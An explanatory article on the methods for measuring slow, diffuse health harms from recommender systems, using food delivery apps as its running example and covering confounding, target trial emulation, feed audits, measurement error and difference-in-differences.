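# Measuring slow, cumulative behavioural harms from deployed recommender systems

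## What slow, cumulative harm is and why it is hard to see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the restaurants at the top of a food-delivery app. Some of the harm they may do is tiny on any given day but affects a great many people, and it becomes visible only after months or years, if anyone looks for it. A delivery app that nudged its users toward slightly heavier meals would do this kind of harm, though establishing whether any app does so is much harder than it sounds.

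### How a recommender picks what people see

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. Candidate generation then narrows the catalogue, which can hold billions of items, to a shortlist, using a fast filter that needs little computation. On social media the shortlist holds about 500 items, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering. In the ranking stage, a model scores each candidate for the user at that moment. A last pass reorders the items, for instance to break up a run of posts from one source.

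The platform's goals enter through the score. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) explains that on most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will interact with the item in various ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery app gives an order a weight of 1 and a click a weight of 0.1. Its model predicts a 4% chance that a certain user will order the burger, a 3% chance that she will order the salad, and a 20% chance that she will click on either. The burger scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 and the salad 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, so the app ranks the burger first, even if nobody wanted her to eat burgers. Ranking by likely reactions, such as clicks, shares and viewing time, is usually called optimising for *engagement*. Platforms seldom optimise for engagement alone, and *Recommended Selves* cites the view of the researchers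 Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that no real platform does.

Food delivery recommenders work similarly, but with a much smaller catalogue. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommender at Wolt, a delivery company owned by DoorDash that operates in more than 30 countries. The candidates are the stores that can currently deliver to the user's address, given distance, opening hours and available couriers. One model uses the user's past purchases, the time and the neighbourhood to predict which store she will buy from next. A second model ranks the stores by combining that prediction with factors such as the store's rating, the delivery price and the share of visits that end in an order.

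A user's response to a recommendation becomes training data for later ones. Wolt, for example, retrains its models every day. Its ranking model learns from four weeks of recent sessions, and within each session only from the stores that the existing system showed the user. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which users' choices shape the training data for a model that then influences their later choices.

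In the invented burger and salad example, suppose 1,000 similar users open the app. Of these, 900 look at the burger in first place and 500 scroll as far as the salad. At the same order rates as before, the burger gets 36 orders and the salad 15. A mild preference of 4 to 3 becomes a sales gap of more than 2 to 1, and a model trained on raw sales would rank the salad even lower.

Engineers know about this problem. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model used by iFood, the largest delivery platform in Latin America, favoured collections of dishes that the app displayed often in its busiest sections, whether or not they suited the user better. To correct this, the team showed randomly chosen collections in 0.5% of recommendations and learned from those. But both companies train their ranking models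 only on sessions that ended in a purchase. Kurovski and colleagues regard the rest as low-intent noise. The training data therefore omits sessions in which a user opens the app, decides not to order and cooks instead.

A loop like this can also affect a population in ways that can't be seen by following a single user. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated repeatedly retraining a recommender on purchase records from Amazon customers. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of things, while total demand became concentrated on fewer items. Anyone who followed one shopper in the simulation would have wrongly concluded that demand across the market was spreading out. The result depends on an assumed model of how people choose.

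### Cumulative harm, diffuse harm and the arithmetic of large numbers

Acute harm happens to an identifiable person at an identifiable time. If an app recommends a peanut dish to a user who has registered a peanut allergy, and she ends up in hospital, everyone involved can tell which recommendation caused the reaction.

Cumulative harm comes from repeated exposures that each have little or no noticeable effect. For example, a user who orders two meals a month, each 300 kilocalories larger than it would otherwise have been, eats an average of 20 extra kilocalories a day, about a fifth of a banana. Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so it shows in population figures but rarely in one person's case. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A midnight notification that deprives ten million people of ten minutes of sleep each is diffuse but not cumulative, because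 the effect is over by morning. A feed that fills with dieting videos over one teenager's winter is cumulative but concentrated, and a parent might well notice it.

*Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, a University of Bristol policy briefing, draws on research that found something close to the teenager's case. Researchers interviewed 27 adolescents aged 14 to 19, who brought their own TikTok and Instagram feeds. Repeated exposure often mattered more to them than any single post, and material that was supportive or fun at first could become a burden through repetition. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this is, or whether the feed caused the low mood or followed it, but they suggest that a moderator who checked those posts one at a time might have approved them all.

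The harm in the food case is both cumulative and diffuse. Suppose an app has 100 million users, and 31% of them have obesity, compared with the 30% who would have it without the app. The increase is only one percentage point, but it amounts to a million more people with obesity.

The people the app harmed are hard to identify. Of the 31 million users with obesity, 30 million would have had it anyway. For one of the 31 million picked at random, the chance that the app made the difference is 1 in 31, or about 3%, assuming it prevented no cases. A blood test could not distinguish the two groups. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see 620 cases instead of 600. If the extra cases built up over five years, that would be four a year, and the doctor could not say which four. A court that asked, person by person, whether the app had more likely than not caused the obesity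 would have to answer no in all 31 million cases, and would be wrong in a million of them.

### The running example: what delivery apps put on the menu

None of those figures comes from a real app. *The Public Health Implications of Online Food Delivery Platforms* (Gupta, Bennett and Peeters, 2026) reviews research on real delivery apps, diet and physical activity. These apps have enough users for small effects on each user to matter. The review cites an estimate of more than 2.2 billion users worldwide in 2025, and a five-country survey in which 36% of 19,877 respondents had used a delivery platform in the previous 30 days.

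The firmest numbers in the review come from studies that classified the items on delivery menus. In *Hunger for Home Delivery*, Wang, Korai and colleagues (2021) downloaded the complete Uber Eats menus of popular independent takeaways in Sydney. They sorted every item into one of 38 categories and labelled it either a healthier "five food group" item or *discretionary*, the Australian guidelines' term for food and drink high in saturated fat, sugar or salt and low in fibre. In *Unhealthy Food at Your Fingertips*, Mahawar, Jia and colleagues (2022) did much the same in New Zealand and included chain restaurants.

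| | Sydney | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 196 | 354 |
| Menu items | 13,841 | 25,877 |
| Share of items that are discretionary | 80.5% | 73.3% |
| Odds ratio, "most popular" label | 2.5 (1.9–3.2) | 2.0 (1.7–2.2) |
| Odds ratio, photo | 1.3 (1.2–1.5) | 1.7 (1.6–1.8) |
| Odds ratio, value bundle | 6.5 (4.8–8.9) | 4.6 (3.2–6.8) |

*Odds ratios compare discretionary with healthier items; brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.*

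In Sydney, 568 of the 11,139 discretionary, or unhealthy, items (5.1%) carried the "Most Popular" label, compared with 57 of the 2,702 healthier items (2.1%). The odds of having the label were about 0.054 (568 to 10,571) for discretionary items and about 0.022 (57 to 2,645) for healthier ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.5.

Unhealthy food dominates these menus and gets more than its share of the prominent spots. This was true in both countries, but the price differences varied. The unhealthy version cost more for two of the three kinds of mixed meal in Sydney, and less for two of the three in New Zealand.

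The counts are weaker evidence about recommenders than they may seem. Gupta and colleagues list algorithmic personalisation among the forces that reinforce unhealthy eating, but both teams that counted menu items browsed without logging in to keep personalised results out of their data. Uber Eats does not publish how it awards the "Most Popular" label. In New Zealand most outlets showed "Picked for you" instead, and Mahawar and colleagues assumed that it meant the same thing. Neither team had data on what people ate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effect on diets speculative.

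### Why a snapshot cannot show cause

Most of the evidence in the review is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one point in time. Such data can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the odds ratio of 2.5. The label may lead customers to order more burgers, or it may only reflect what they were already ordering. Restaurant owners may also promote the dishes that bring in money with better photos and a bundle deal, in which case those dishes would outsell the salad on a paper menu too.

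Surveys of people have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues cite two surveys from Indian cities in which working adults who often used delivery apps also preferred unhealthy food and ate larger portions. The apps may have changed their tastes, or people with those tastes may have installed them.

Researchers would like to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people without the exposure. For a woman in Sydney who has used the app for three years, it is what she would weigh today if she had never used it. Nobody can observe that, so every method in this field uses other people, or other times, as a stand-in. A cross-sectional comparison uses non-users. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* that this works only if researchers already know what the outcomes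 were before the exposure began, or can assume that they were the same in both groups.

They usually were not. *Confounding* is a difference between exposed and unexposed people that affects the outcome and is mistaken for an effect of the exposure. The review includes an example from a survey of 2,010 Australian adults, in which those who had used a delivery app in the past month were more likely to meet the guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week. Gupta and colleagues suspect that age, rather than app use, explains this, because app users tend to be young and young people tend to exercise more. This confounder is easy to spot because the result is so odd. If the survey had found that app users exercised less, as expected, fewer readers would have looked for one.

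The most reliable way to separate the ranking's effect from differences between users is a *randomised experiment*. The company assigns each user at random, with equal odds, to either the usual ranking or one that puts healthier dishes first. On average, the two groups then match in age, income, appetite and love of cooking, and also in all the traits that nobody thought to measure.

Without a coin, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, a change in exposure that they did not assign but that lets them compare similar exposed and unexposed groups. An app might reach one town in the spring and a similar town the following year, for reasons that have nothing to do with what the residents eat. A *quasi-experimental design* is the method that turns such an event into an estimate, for example by comparing how much residents' weight changed in each town over that year. (Usage varies. de Vocht,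 Katikireddi and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, go through several rival ways of drawing the line between the two terms.)

The classic case is John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London. Two companies piped Thames water to the same districts, and which one served a given house was nearly random. After one company moved its intake upstream, its customers died of cholera at a much lower rate, which was strong evidence that the disease travelled in the water.

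The comparison depends entirely on exposure being "close to a matter of chance", which is hard to prove. de Vocht and colleagues give the example of a fast-food chain that chose to print calories on its menus. Its customers may differ from other chains' customers in ways that no dataset records. Similarly, a delivery company picks its launch towns for commercial reasons, so anyone who compares towns has to argue that those reasons do not also affect diet.

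### Why food researchers gave up on waiting for trials

People who study the older kind of food environment, the shops and restaurants near someone's home, faced these problems long before delivery apps existed. Most of their early work was cross-sectional too. They worried most about self-selection. People choose where to live, and someone who loves to cook may choose a street near a good market, so some of the difference between residents near markets and residents near burger bars existed before they moved in.

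A randomised trial would settle whether the food outlets in a neighbourhood affect what people eat, but almost nobody can assign people to neighbourhoods at random and keep them there for a decade. *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake* (Atanasova, Kusuma and colleagues, 2022) collected 58 studies with designs that can support causal claims, 30 of them randomised trials. Most of the trials lasted less than three months. A rare exception followed 1,935 first-year students in university dormitories for a year and related their weight to the food outlets within a quarter of a mile. The non-randomised studies generally ran for more than a year, and one used 25 years of data on 12,174 adults.

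Natural experiments appeal largely because of that difference in length. Craig and colleagues recommend them for studying very long-term outcomes and effects that a change was not meant to produce. A recommender's influence on body weight fits both descriptions fairly well. Even so, researchers were slow to adopt the approach. In *Using natural experiments to improve public health evidence*, Crane, Bohn-Goldbaum and colleagues (2020) found 46 self-described natural experiments on obesity prevention between 1997 and 2017, most of them from the last five years.

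Atanasova and colleagues deliberately excluded online food environments because different social and psychological mechanisms operate there and online shoppers are not typical of the population. The study designs can still be used for apps, but the effect sizes may not carry over.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

One way companies and regulators learn that a product hurts people is through incident reports, which describe specific events. An allergic reaction to peanuts fits this format, but a gain of four kilograms over three years has no date to put on the form. Incident databases are therefore skewed toward acute events.

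To complain about a harm, a person has to know what caused it. The woman in Sydney would struggle to tell, because she has also changed jobs, turned 30 and stopped cycling to work, and she cannot see what her screen would have shown under a different ranking. She may not even feel wronged. In a British interview study that Gupta and colleagues cite, people who used delivery apps expected the food to be unhealthy and were not looking for anything else.

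Companies' own product tests also fail to reveal slow harm, although on paper they are what an epidemiologist would ask for. In an *A/B test*, a company splits its users at random between two versions of the product. Wolt assigned half of all registered users to each version, for two weeks in its ten largest markets and later for three weeks in every country. iFood's tests covered 5–10% of its users and ran for two to four weeks. The tests are large enough to detect small effects. Kurovski and colleagues could distinguish a 0.16% rise in the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in an order, from chance.

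These studies are limited in what they can show about health by what they measured and for how long. Wolt's target metrics were the conversion rate and the rate of first orders from a new store, and Granado and colleagues measured only whether users placed an order. By these measures, fried chicken counts the same as lentil soup. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms need data other than engagement, such as user surveys, to find out what people value over the long term. Measuring effects on health would take at least that, and probably some record of what people ordered.

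Even with better metrics, a two-week test would still be too short. Atanasova and colleagues found five studies, lasting two to six months, of how discounts and other financial incentives affect body mass index. None found any change, and it is impossible to tell whether the incentives had no effect or the studies ended too soon. Early results can also show effects that do not last. When 104 chain restaurants began printing calorie counts on their menus, customers immediately bought fewer calories, but the effect had disappeared a year later.

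Each test also compares a new version only with the one it would replace. Wolt tested its first new ranker against the old system, the second against the first and the third against the second, all within about a year. Suppose each of twenty successive updates added 5 kilocalories to the average order. No single test would give anyone a reason to stop the update, but after all twenty the average order would contain 100 more kilocalories, and no users would be left on the original version for comparison.

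## Defining the harm and measuring exposure

Suppose again that twenty updates to a delivery app have added 100 kilocalories to the average order. That is a harm compared with the app's original version, but the current orders may still be an improvement on the takeaways customers used to order by phone. To test the claim that an app "makes people eat badly", researchers must first specify which people it concerns, what they would otherwise have done and how long the effect should take to appear.

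### Writing down the trial one would run

Epidemiologists settle these points by writing a protocol for the randomised trial they would run if they could, the *target trial*. In *target trial emulation*, they then match each part of the protocol as closely as they can with existing data. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts as eligibility, the strategies compared, assignment, follow-up, outcomes, the effect of interest and the analysis plan.

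For the delivery app, the worry turns into at least two different trials.

| | Trial of the ranking | Trial of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults opening their first delivery account | Adults in the delivery area who have not used a delivery app for a year |
| What it compares | The usual ranking, trained on clicks and orders, with the same restaurants sorted by distance | Starting to use the app with carrying on without it |
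| Assignment | Random; users do not know which ranking they have | Random; people know |
| Start | First opening of the app | Day of assignment |
| Outcomes | Energy and salt per order; weekly diet at 6 and 12 months; body mass index at 24 months | Weekly diet at 6 and 12 months; body mass index at 24 months |
| Follow-up | 24 months, including people who stop ordering | 24 months, including people who never order |
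| Main effect of interest | Average effect on everyone assigned | Average effect on everyone assigned |
| Who could emulate it | The company, or researchers with its logs | Researchers with a long-running survey that dates people's first use |

A company could run the trial of the ranking on its own users. Outside researchers can rarely tell which customer got which ranking, so they mostly study the app as a whole, whose effect may differ from that of the ranking. Even an app that listed restaurants in random order would let people order from dozens of kitchens without leaving home, which might be enough to change what they eat. Sorting by distance isn't neutral either, since it favours burgers on a street full of burger bars. The trial can therefore only show whether one ranking is worse than another.

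The average effect on everyone assigned is the *intention-to-treat effect*. It includes people who install the app and forget about it, so it suits questions about whole populations. Nutrition researchers often want to know instead what happens to people who stick to a diet for years. *Best (but oft forgotten) practices* (Fridén, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is harder to estimate. A man who gains weight from deliveries in his first year may delete the app in his second because of the weight gain. His weight is then a result of earlier use and a cause of later use. If researchers adjust for weight in the ordinary way, they remove part of the effect they want to measure, but if they don't adjust for it, the confounding remains. Techniques called g-methods deal with this, but they need repeated measurements of both diet and weight.

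In a trial, eligibility, assignment and follow-up all begin on the same date, called *time zero*, but researchers using existing data have to choose that date themselves, and they often choose badly. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 drug studies in which 70% had a bias that came from the design.

Hormone therapy after the menopause is the best-known example of how studying existing users can hide a harm. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking hormones than among women who were not. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women given hormones. Other researchers then reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who were not, and also found more heart disease in the hormone group. Many of the women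 most prone to harm had already dropped out of the user group before the original comparison began.

Delivery apps could easily produce the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app, and it makes 200 of them gain 5 kilograms in the first year while the rest gain nothing. The average effect is 1 kilogram. If half of the 200 delete the app because of the weight gain, a researcher who recruits current users at the end of the year will find 900 people with an average gain of 0.56 kilograms. If she only starts weighing them then, she may find no gain.

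A related mistake is to group people by what they do after time zero. Someone who develops diabetes in month three and stops ordering pizza will end the study with few orders, so an analyst who groups people by total orders will classify them as a light user who developed diabetes. Hansford and colleagues describe a demonstration on chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with this kind of flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, as though the treatment had cut the event rate by 44%. A design modelled on the actual trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with the trial's result.

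*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall, and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely followed the trial's design. This is encouraging for medicines, which made up 99 of the 106 pairs. But the review excluded behavioural and lifestyle interventions as too hard to standardise, so it offers little guidance on diets or apps.

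Emulation also does not correct for differences that nobody recorded. People may start ordering deliveries because they have had a baby, lost a partner or taken a job with night shifts, and any of these could affect their weight. For this reason, Vart (2026) would prefer the word "approximation" in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*. Whatever it is called, the exercise at least shows readers where the data fall short of the trial.

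### Choosing an outcome along the causal chain

If a recommender affects disease, it does so in steps. The ranking changes which items people see, which changes what they order, then what they eat in a week, then their body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and finally their risk of illnesses such as diabetes.

The platform and the user's past behaviour almost entirely determine which items a food-ordering app shows, and those items change within seconds of a new ranking. But a screen full of burgers doesn't harm someone who orders a salad. Orders respond within days and appear in the company's logs, but they don't show what the customer eats elsewhere, or whether a heavy dinner leads them to skip breakfast. Weekly diet includes these changes, but to measure it researchers usually have to rely on people's memories of what they ate. BMI takes months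 or years to respond, and diabetes can take decades, by which time the person may have used several apps.

The effect also shrinks when it is averaged over all of a user's meals and then over the whole population. In a 2022 survey of 3,544 adults in Great Britain, 25% had ordered a meal through an online platform in the previous week (Hoenink, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Physical and online food outlet availability*). Suppose one of a user's 21 weekly meals is delivered, and the ranking makes that meal 10% larger. If her meals are otherwise about the same size, her weekly intake rises by about 0.5%. If a quarter of the population eats like her and the rest never order, average intake rises by about 0.1%. Holidays, illness and the weather change average intake by much more.

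Measuring only the early links, where the signal is clear, is not enough, because a change there may never reach the later ones. In one of the short discount trials that Atanasova and colleagues reviewed, with 151 Dutch adults from low-income groups, people offered half-price fruit and vegetables bought and ate more of them, but their BMI did not change. They may have added the vegetables to their usual dinner.

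It is therefore sensible to choose at least one early outcome and one late one before the analysis begins. If a study finds an effect on orders but not on weight, people may have compensated, or the study may have been too short. An effect on weight alone would suggest that something other than the ranking was responsible.

### From a postcode to a screen

Exposure also comes in degrees. Take the woman in Sydney from the previous section, with some invented details. Uber Eats delivers to her street, so the platform is *available* to her. She has an account and spends 40 minutes a week in the app. Last month she placed six orders. She found two in the ranked list on the home screen and four by searching for the same noodle shop, so the recommender contributed to a third of her orders. Of the dishes on that home screen, 80% were burgers, fried chicken and similar food.

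A study could use any of these five facts to measure her exposure. Availability is the crudest measure, because it is the same for her neighbour who has never installed the app. It is also the least affected by her own tastes, which influence it only through her choice of neighbourhood. The content of her home screen is closest to the supposed cause of harm, but it partly reflects her past clicks on burgers. Finer measures reduce dilution but make confounding worse.

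*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) divides exposure differently, using a distinction from air pollution research. In that field, *ambient* exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, and *personal* exposure is the amount an individual takes in. By analogy, ambient AI exposure comes from algorithms that rank search results, curate feeds and set the order in which emergency patients are seen, whether or not the people affected chose to use AI. Personal exposure is deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice.

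Parikh and colleagues suggest studying ambient exposure through natural experiments and comparisons between populations, and personal exposure through cohort studies, which follow individuals over time. Unlike polluted air, AI may also benefit people, and the researchers expect that moderate use could help where heavy use harms. If so, a study that tested only for a straight-line relation between hours of use and health could miss both effects.

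Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders combine the personal and the ambient, because someone scrolling through a curated feed is making a personal choice inside an ambient system. The same is true of delivery apps, where the customer decides how often to look and the company decides what comes first. The ambient part might even affect people who never order online, for example if a restaurant stopped selling salads to everyone because the app never showed them.

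Standard methods of causal inference assume that one person's exposure does not affect anyone else's outcome, and that everyone exposed receives the same treatment. AI breaks both assumptions, according to Parikh and colleagues. One user's behaviour can alter what the system shows to others, a form of *spillover*. And because the system adapts to each user, an hour a day on one app is a different treatment for each of them. Model updates also change the treatment between measurements, so a ten-year study of a feed follows people through a long series of different systems.

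Nutrition research has a similar problem. Fridén and colleagues give the example of a low-carbohydrate diet score, on which one person may reach the top quarter by eating leafy greens and another by eating processed meat. An average effect for that group is hard to interpret and may not hold in a country where people eat more greens. Using a delivery app is at least as broad a category as scoring high on such a scale.

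Parikh and colleagues work through one example, the effect of sustained chatbot use on depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis. They would measure exposure over 12 months with self-reports and the phone's record of app use. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire for adolescents. They would adjust for earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use and peer relationships.

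Parikh and colleagues also list problems the study could face. Teenagers who are prone to depression may seek out a chatbot for support, in which case the illness leads to the use. Time with the chatbot replaces other activities, and losing those may cause the harm. "Daily use" is hard to define when platforms change, and the chatbot a teenager uses in December may differ from the one she used in January. The example describes a study design and reports no results. They know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

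### What each source of data covers

No single source covers the whole path from screen to health.

| Source | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Users and non-users; diet, mood and background | What was on the screen; anything people misremember |
| Platform logs | Items shown, clicked and bought | Non-users, other platforms, life offline |
| Data that users donate | The real history of a known person, which researchers can link to a survey | People who don't volunteer; often, items shown but ignored |
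| Audits with automated accounts | What the system recommends after known behaviour | Real people, and any effect on them |
| Health records | Diagnoses and prescriptions over many years | App use; much about people who rarely see a doctor |

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), a study from Melbourne, shows how much a good survey can measure. It analysed data on 1,195 young people who had answered questionnaires every year since they were about nine. It related social media use in one year to mental health in the next, adjusting for mental health, sleep, bullying and other factors from the year before. Using social media for more than two hours a day was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents than using it for less than one hour (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9).

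The study measured exposure before the harm and adjusted thoroughly for other differences between the girls, though unmeasured differences could still explain some of the gap. Its measure of exposure was a single question about hours of social media use on a normal school day. A girl who spent three hours on football clips would have given the same answer as one who spent three hours on dieting videos. The result therefore concerns time on social media and can't show whether a different ranking would have helped.

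Platform logs would show whether users saw content such as football or dieting, where the company or the law gives researchers access. But the logs cover only people who use the platform, so they lack a comparison group of non-users. Parikh and colleagues liken a health study based on platform data to a study of smoking that includes only people who buy cigarettes.

Health records include people who use no apps, but doctors fill them in for other purposes. Vart cites an analysis of records at a New York hospital in which smoking status was "unknown" for 36.4% of patients and changed implausibly for 54.5%, for instance from current smoker to never smoker. Doctors also record BMI less often than other basic information, and mostly for patients with several illnesses. If a study of delivery apps took weights from such records, it would have the most data on people who were already unwell.

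### Measuring what a feed recommends

Audits with automated accounts measure the grade of exposure that surveys miss. In January 2026, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi used one to measure how much mental health content TikTok recommends, and to whom (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026). They ran 30 new accounts with American internet addresses for seven days. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, using phrases such as "depression help".

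After that, a program scrolled through 40 videos a day in each account's "For You" feed, staying on each for about seven seconds. In two of the three groups, a language model meanwhile judged whether the video was about mental health. One of these groups then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else, while the other did the reverse. The third group watched every video for six to eight seconds. The two kinds of search and three kinds of behaviour made six combinations of five accounts each, which together collected 8,727 videos.

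An account's behaviour affected how many mental health videos it saw far more than its initial search did. These videos made up about 45% of what the lingering accounts saw, whichever phrases they had started with, compared with 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike and 11–13% for those that avoided mental health videos. The search did affect the kind of videos shown. Among the lingering accounts, potentially harmful videos were 27% of the total after a search that expressed distress and 18% after a search for help. Some of these concerned suicide or self-harm, but "toxic positivity", which dismisses illness with cheerfulness, and amateur self-diagnosis were more common.

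Every account scrolled through the same number of videos, so a study that counted videos would have assigned all 30 the same exposure. This is a quantified example of Parikh and colleagues' point that one label can cover different treatments.

A person checked the model's labels on 100 videos and found that it had missed no video about mental health, but that 37% of those it had flagged were about something else. The model flagged a quarter of all the videos in the study, so if the check is representative, about 9% of the videos the accounts saw were false alarms. The large gap between lingering and avoiding remains, because false alarms inflate both figures. The finding that avoidance never brings exposure down to zero is much less certain, since false alarms could account for most of the 11–13%.

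Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that about 42% of the videos in the lingering accounts' "For You" feed alone were potentially harmful, compared with the 27% and 18% for all videos. The searches supplied only 14 of the roughly 290 videos each account watched, too few to explain the difference.

Audits of this kind describe a system's response to one pattern of behaviour in one week. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok accounts saw less of a topic after marking its videos "Not Interested", but that the topic often dominated the feed again once the accounts resumed watching it. A measurement from a single day would miss these changes. For a cumulative harm, total exposure over time matters more. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran simulated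 YouTube users through 30 rounds of recommendations and tracked both cumulative harmful exposure and the change by the end.

Real users may not behave like these programs. Even an accurate audit of the feed measures only exposure, which is the first step in the chain that leads to harm.

### More restaurants, more orders, no extra weight

Availability is at the other end of the scale, and researchers can measure it for a whole country without asking anyone's permission. For *Associations between online food outlet access and online food delivery service use* (2021), Keeble, Adams and colleagues collected the delivery areas of all 33,204 outlets on Just Eat in November 2019, when it was the largest delivery platform in the United Kingdom. They matched these areas to the postcodes of 3,067 adults who had answered a food survey in the same weeks. The typical respondent could order from 85 outlets.

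The team divided respondents into quarters by the number of outlets. After adjustment for age, education, nearby restaurants and other factors, the odds of having ordered through a delivery service in the past week were 71% higher in the top quarter (at least 182 outlets) than in the bottom quarter (at most 34), an odds ratio of 1.71 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.68). The number of outlets was not associated with BMI or obesity after adjustment.

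Rough arithmetic suggests that this comparison would have missed even a large effect of delivery apps on weight. Suppose 12% of people in the bottom quarter had ordered in the past week. Odds 71% higher would make that about 19% in the top quarter, a difference of seven percentage points. If ordering regularly raised a person's BMI by a full unit, or about 3 kilograms for someone of average height, average BMI in the top quarter would be only 0.07 higher. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two quarters by about 0.3, because BMI had a standard deviation of 5.3 in the sample and each quarter had around 640 people with a usable figure.

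*Social inequalities in the use of online food delivery services* (2024) measured use instead of availability and got a very different result. People who used takeaway delivery apps were 84% more likely to be living with obesity than people who did not (95% confidence interval 20% to 182%). Comparing users with non-users avoids most of the dilution, but it reintroduces the problem that users may differ from non-users in other ways. The two results are consistent with the apps causing weight gain, but also with heavier people being more likely to use them.

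Keeble and colleagues also suggest that their result may have been null because ordering online had only recently become common and weight had not had time to change. They measured exposure coarsely, covering one platform and assuming that everyone in a postcode district, typically home to about 24,000 people, had the same choice.

Hoenink and colleagues improved on this for 2022 with data from three platforms at the level of full postcodes. One standard deviation more outlets online was associated with 19% more frequent online ordering and 9% more meals prepared outside the home, after adjusting for nearby restaurants. They did not study weight, and they could not build the better measure for 2019 because there was no way to collect what the websites had shown three years earlier. Researchers who may want to study a slow harm in 2030 therefore need to start recording exposure now.

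### How random error shrinks an estimate

Even a well-chosen measure of exposure contains errors, and errors that are purely random still bias the result. Suppose a survey asks people how many delivery orders they place per week. Some answer too high and some too low, and the errors have nothing to do with their true habits or their weight. In a simple regression of weight on reported orders, the estimated effect of one more order will on average be

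estimated effect = true effect × V(true) ÷ (V(true) + V(error))

where V(true) is the variance of people's true weekly orders and V(error) is the variance of the mistakes. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate moves toward zero.

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so an app that truly adds 0.4 BMI units for each weekly order will appear to add 0.2. This happens because many people who report five orders a week overestimate and really place three or four. Their weight reflects their real habits, so the group differs less from everyone else than true five-a-week customers would.

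A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 0.2 but does not remove the bias. The error also makes an effect harder to detect. In this example, a study would need about twice as many people to have the same chance of finding it.

Researchers can correct the estimate if they know how large the errors are. One remedy that Fridén and colleagues mention is *regression calibration*. Researchers obtain accurate data for a subgroup, such as order histories from 200 volunteers, and work out how true orders relate to reported ones. If true orders rise by 0.5 for each extra order reported, they divide the estimate of 0.2 by 0.5 and recover 0.4. This assumes the volunteers misremember in the same way as everyone else.

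It also assumes that the errors are random. If people with obesity leave out more of their orders because they are more embarrassed about them, the estimate can be too low or too high, or even have the wrong sign. Errors in other variables can also bias the estimate. Suppose smokers order more takeaways and weigh less. An analyst who adjusts for smoking with records like those from the New York hospital will remove only part of that difference, and the app will look safer than it is. If smokers weighed more, the same errors would make the app look more dangerous. A small estimate from noisy data may therefore be too small or too large.

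## Comparing places that got a platform earlier and later

*Impact of Super Apps on the Nutrition Transition* (Elmira and Suryahadi, 2025) estimates how Gojek and Grab, the two largest "super apps" in Indonesia, affected people's weight. Both apps offer food delivery alongside motorbike taxis, parcel delivery, payments and household help. Between January 2015 and March 2018, at least one of them launched in 158 of the country's 497 districts, and the other 339 had neither. The study combines the launch dates with data from a national health survey that weighed and measured adults in 2013 and again in 2018.

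### Subtracting twice

In 2018, obesity was 2.38 percentage points more common among adults in districts with an app than in districts without one. But the gap had already been 1.40 points in 2013, before either app arrived. *Difference-in-differences* takes the change over time in the exposed group and subtracts the change over the same time in a comparison group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

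This equals the new gap minus the old one, so the raw estimate is 2.38 − 1.40 = 0.98 points, or about one extra case of obesity per 100 adults.

Comparing each district with its own past removes lasting differences between districts, such as the greater wealth of those where the apps launched, and comparing the two groups of districts removes changes that happened everywhere, such as a national fall in the price of instant noodles. The estimate still includes anything else that changed more in one group than in the other. If faster income growth in the districts with apps had added half a point to obesity there, the apps' true effect would be 0.48 points.

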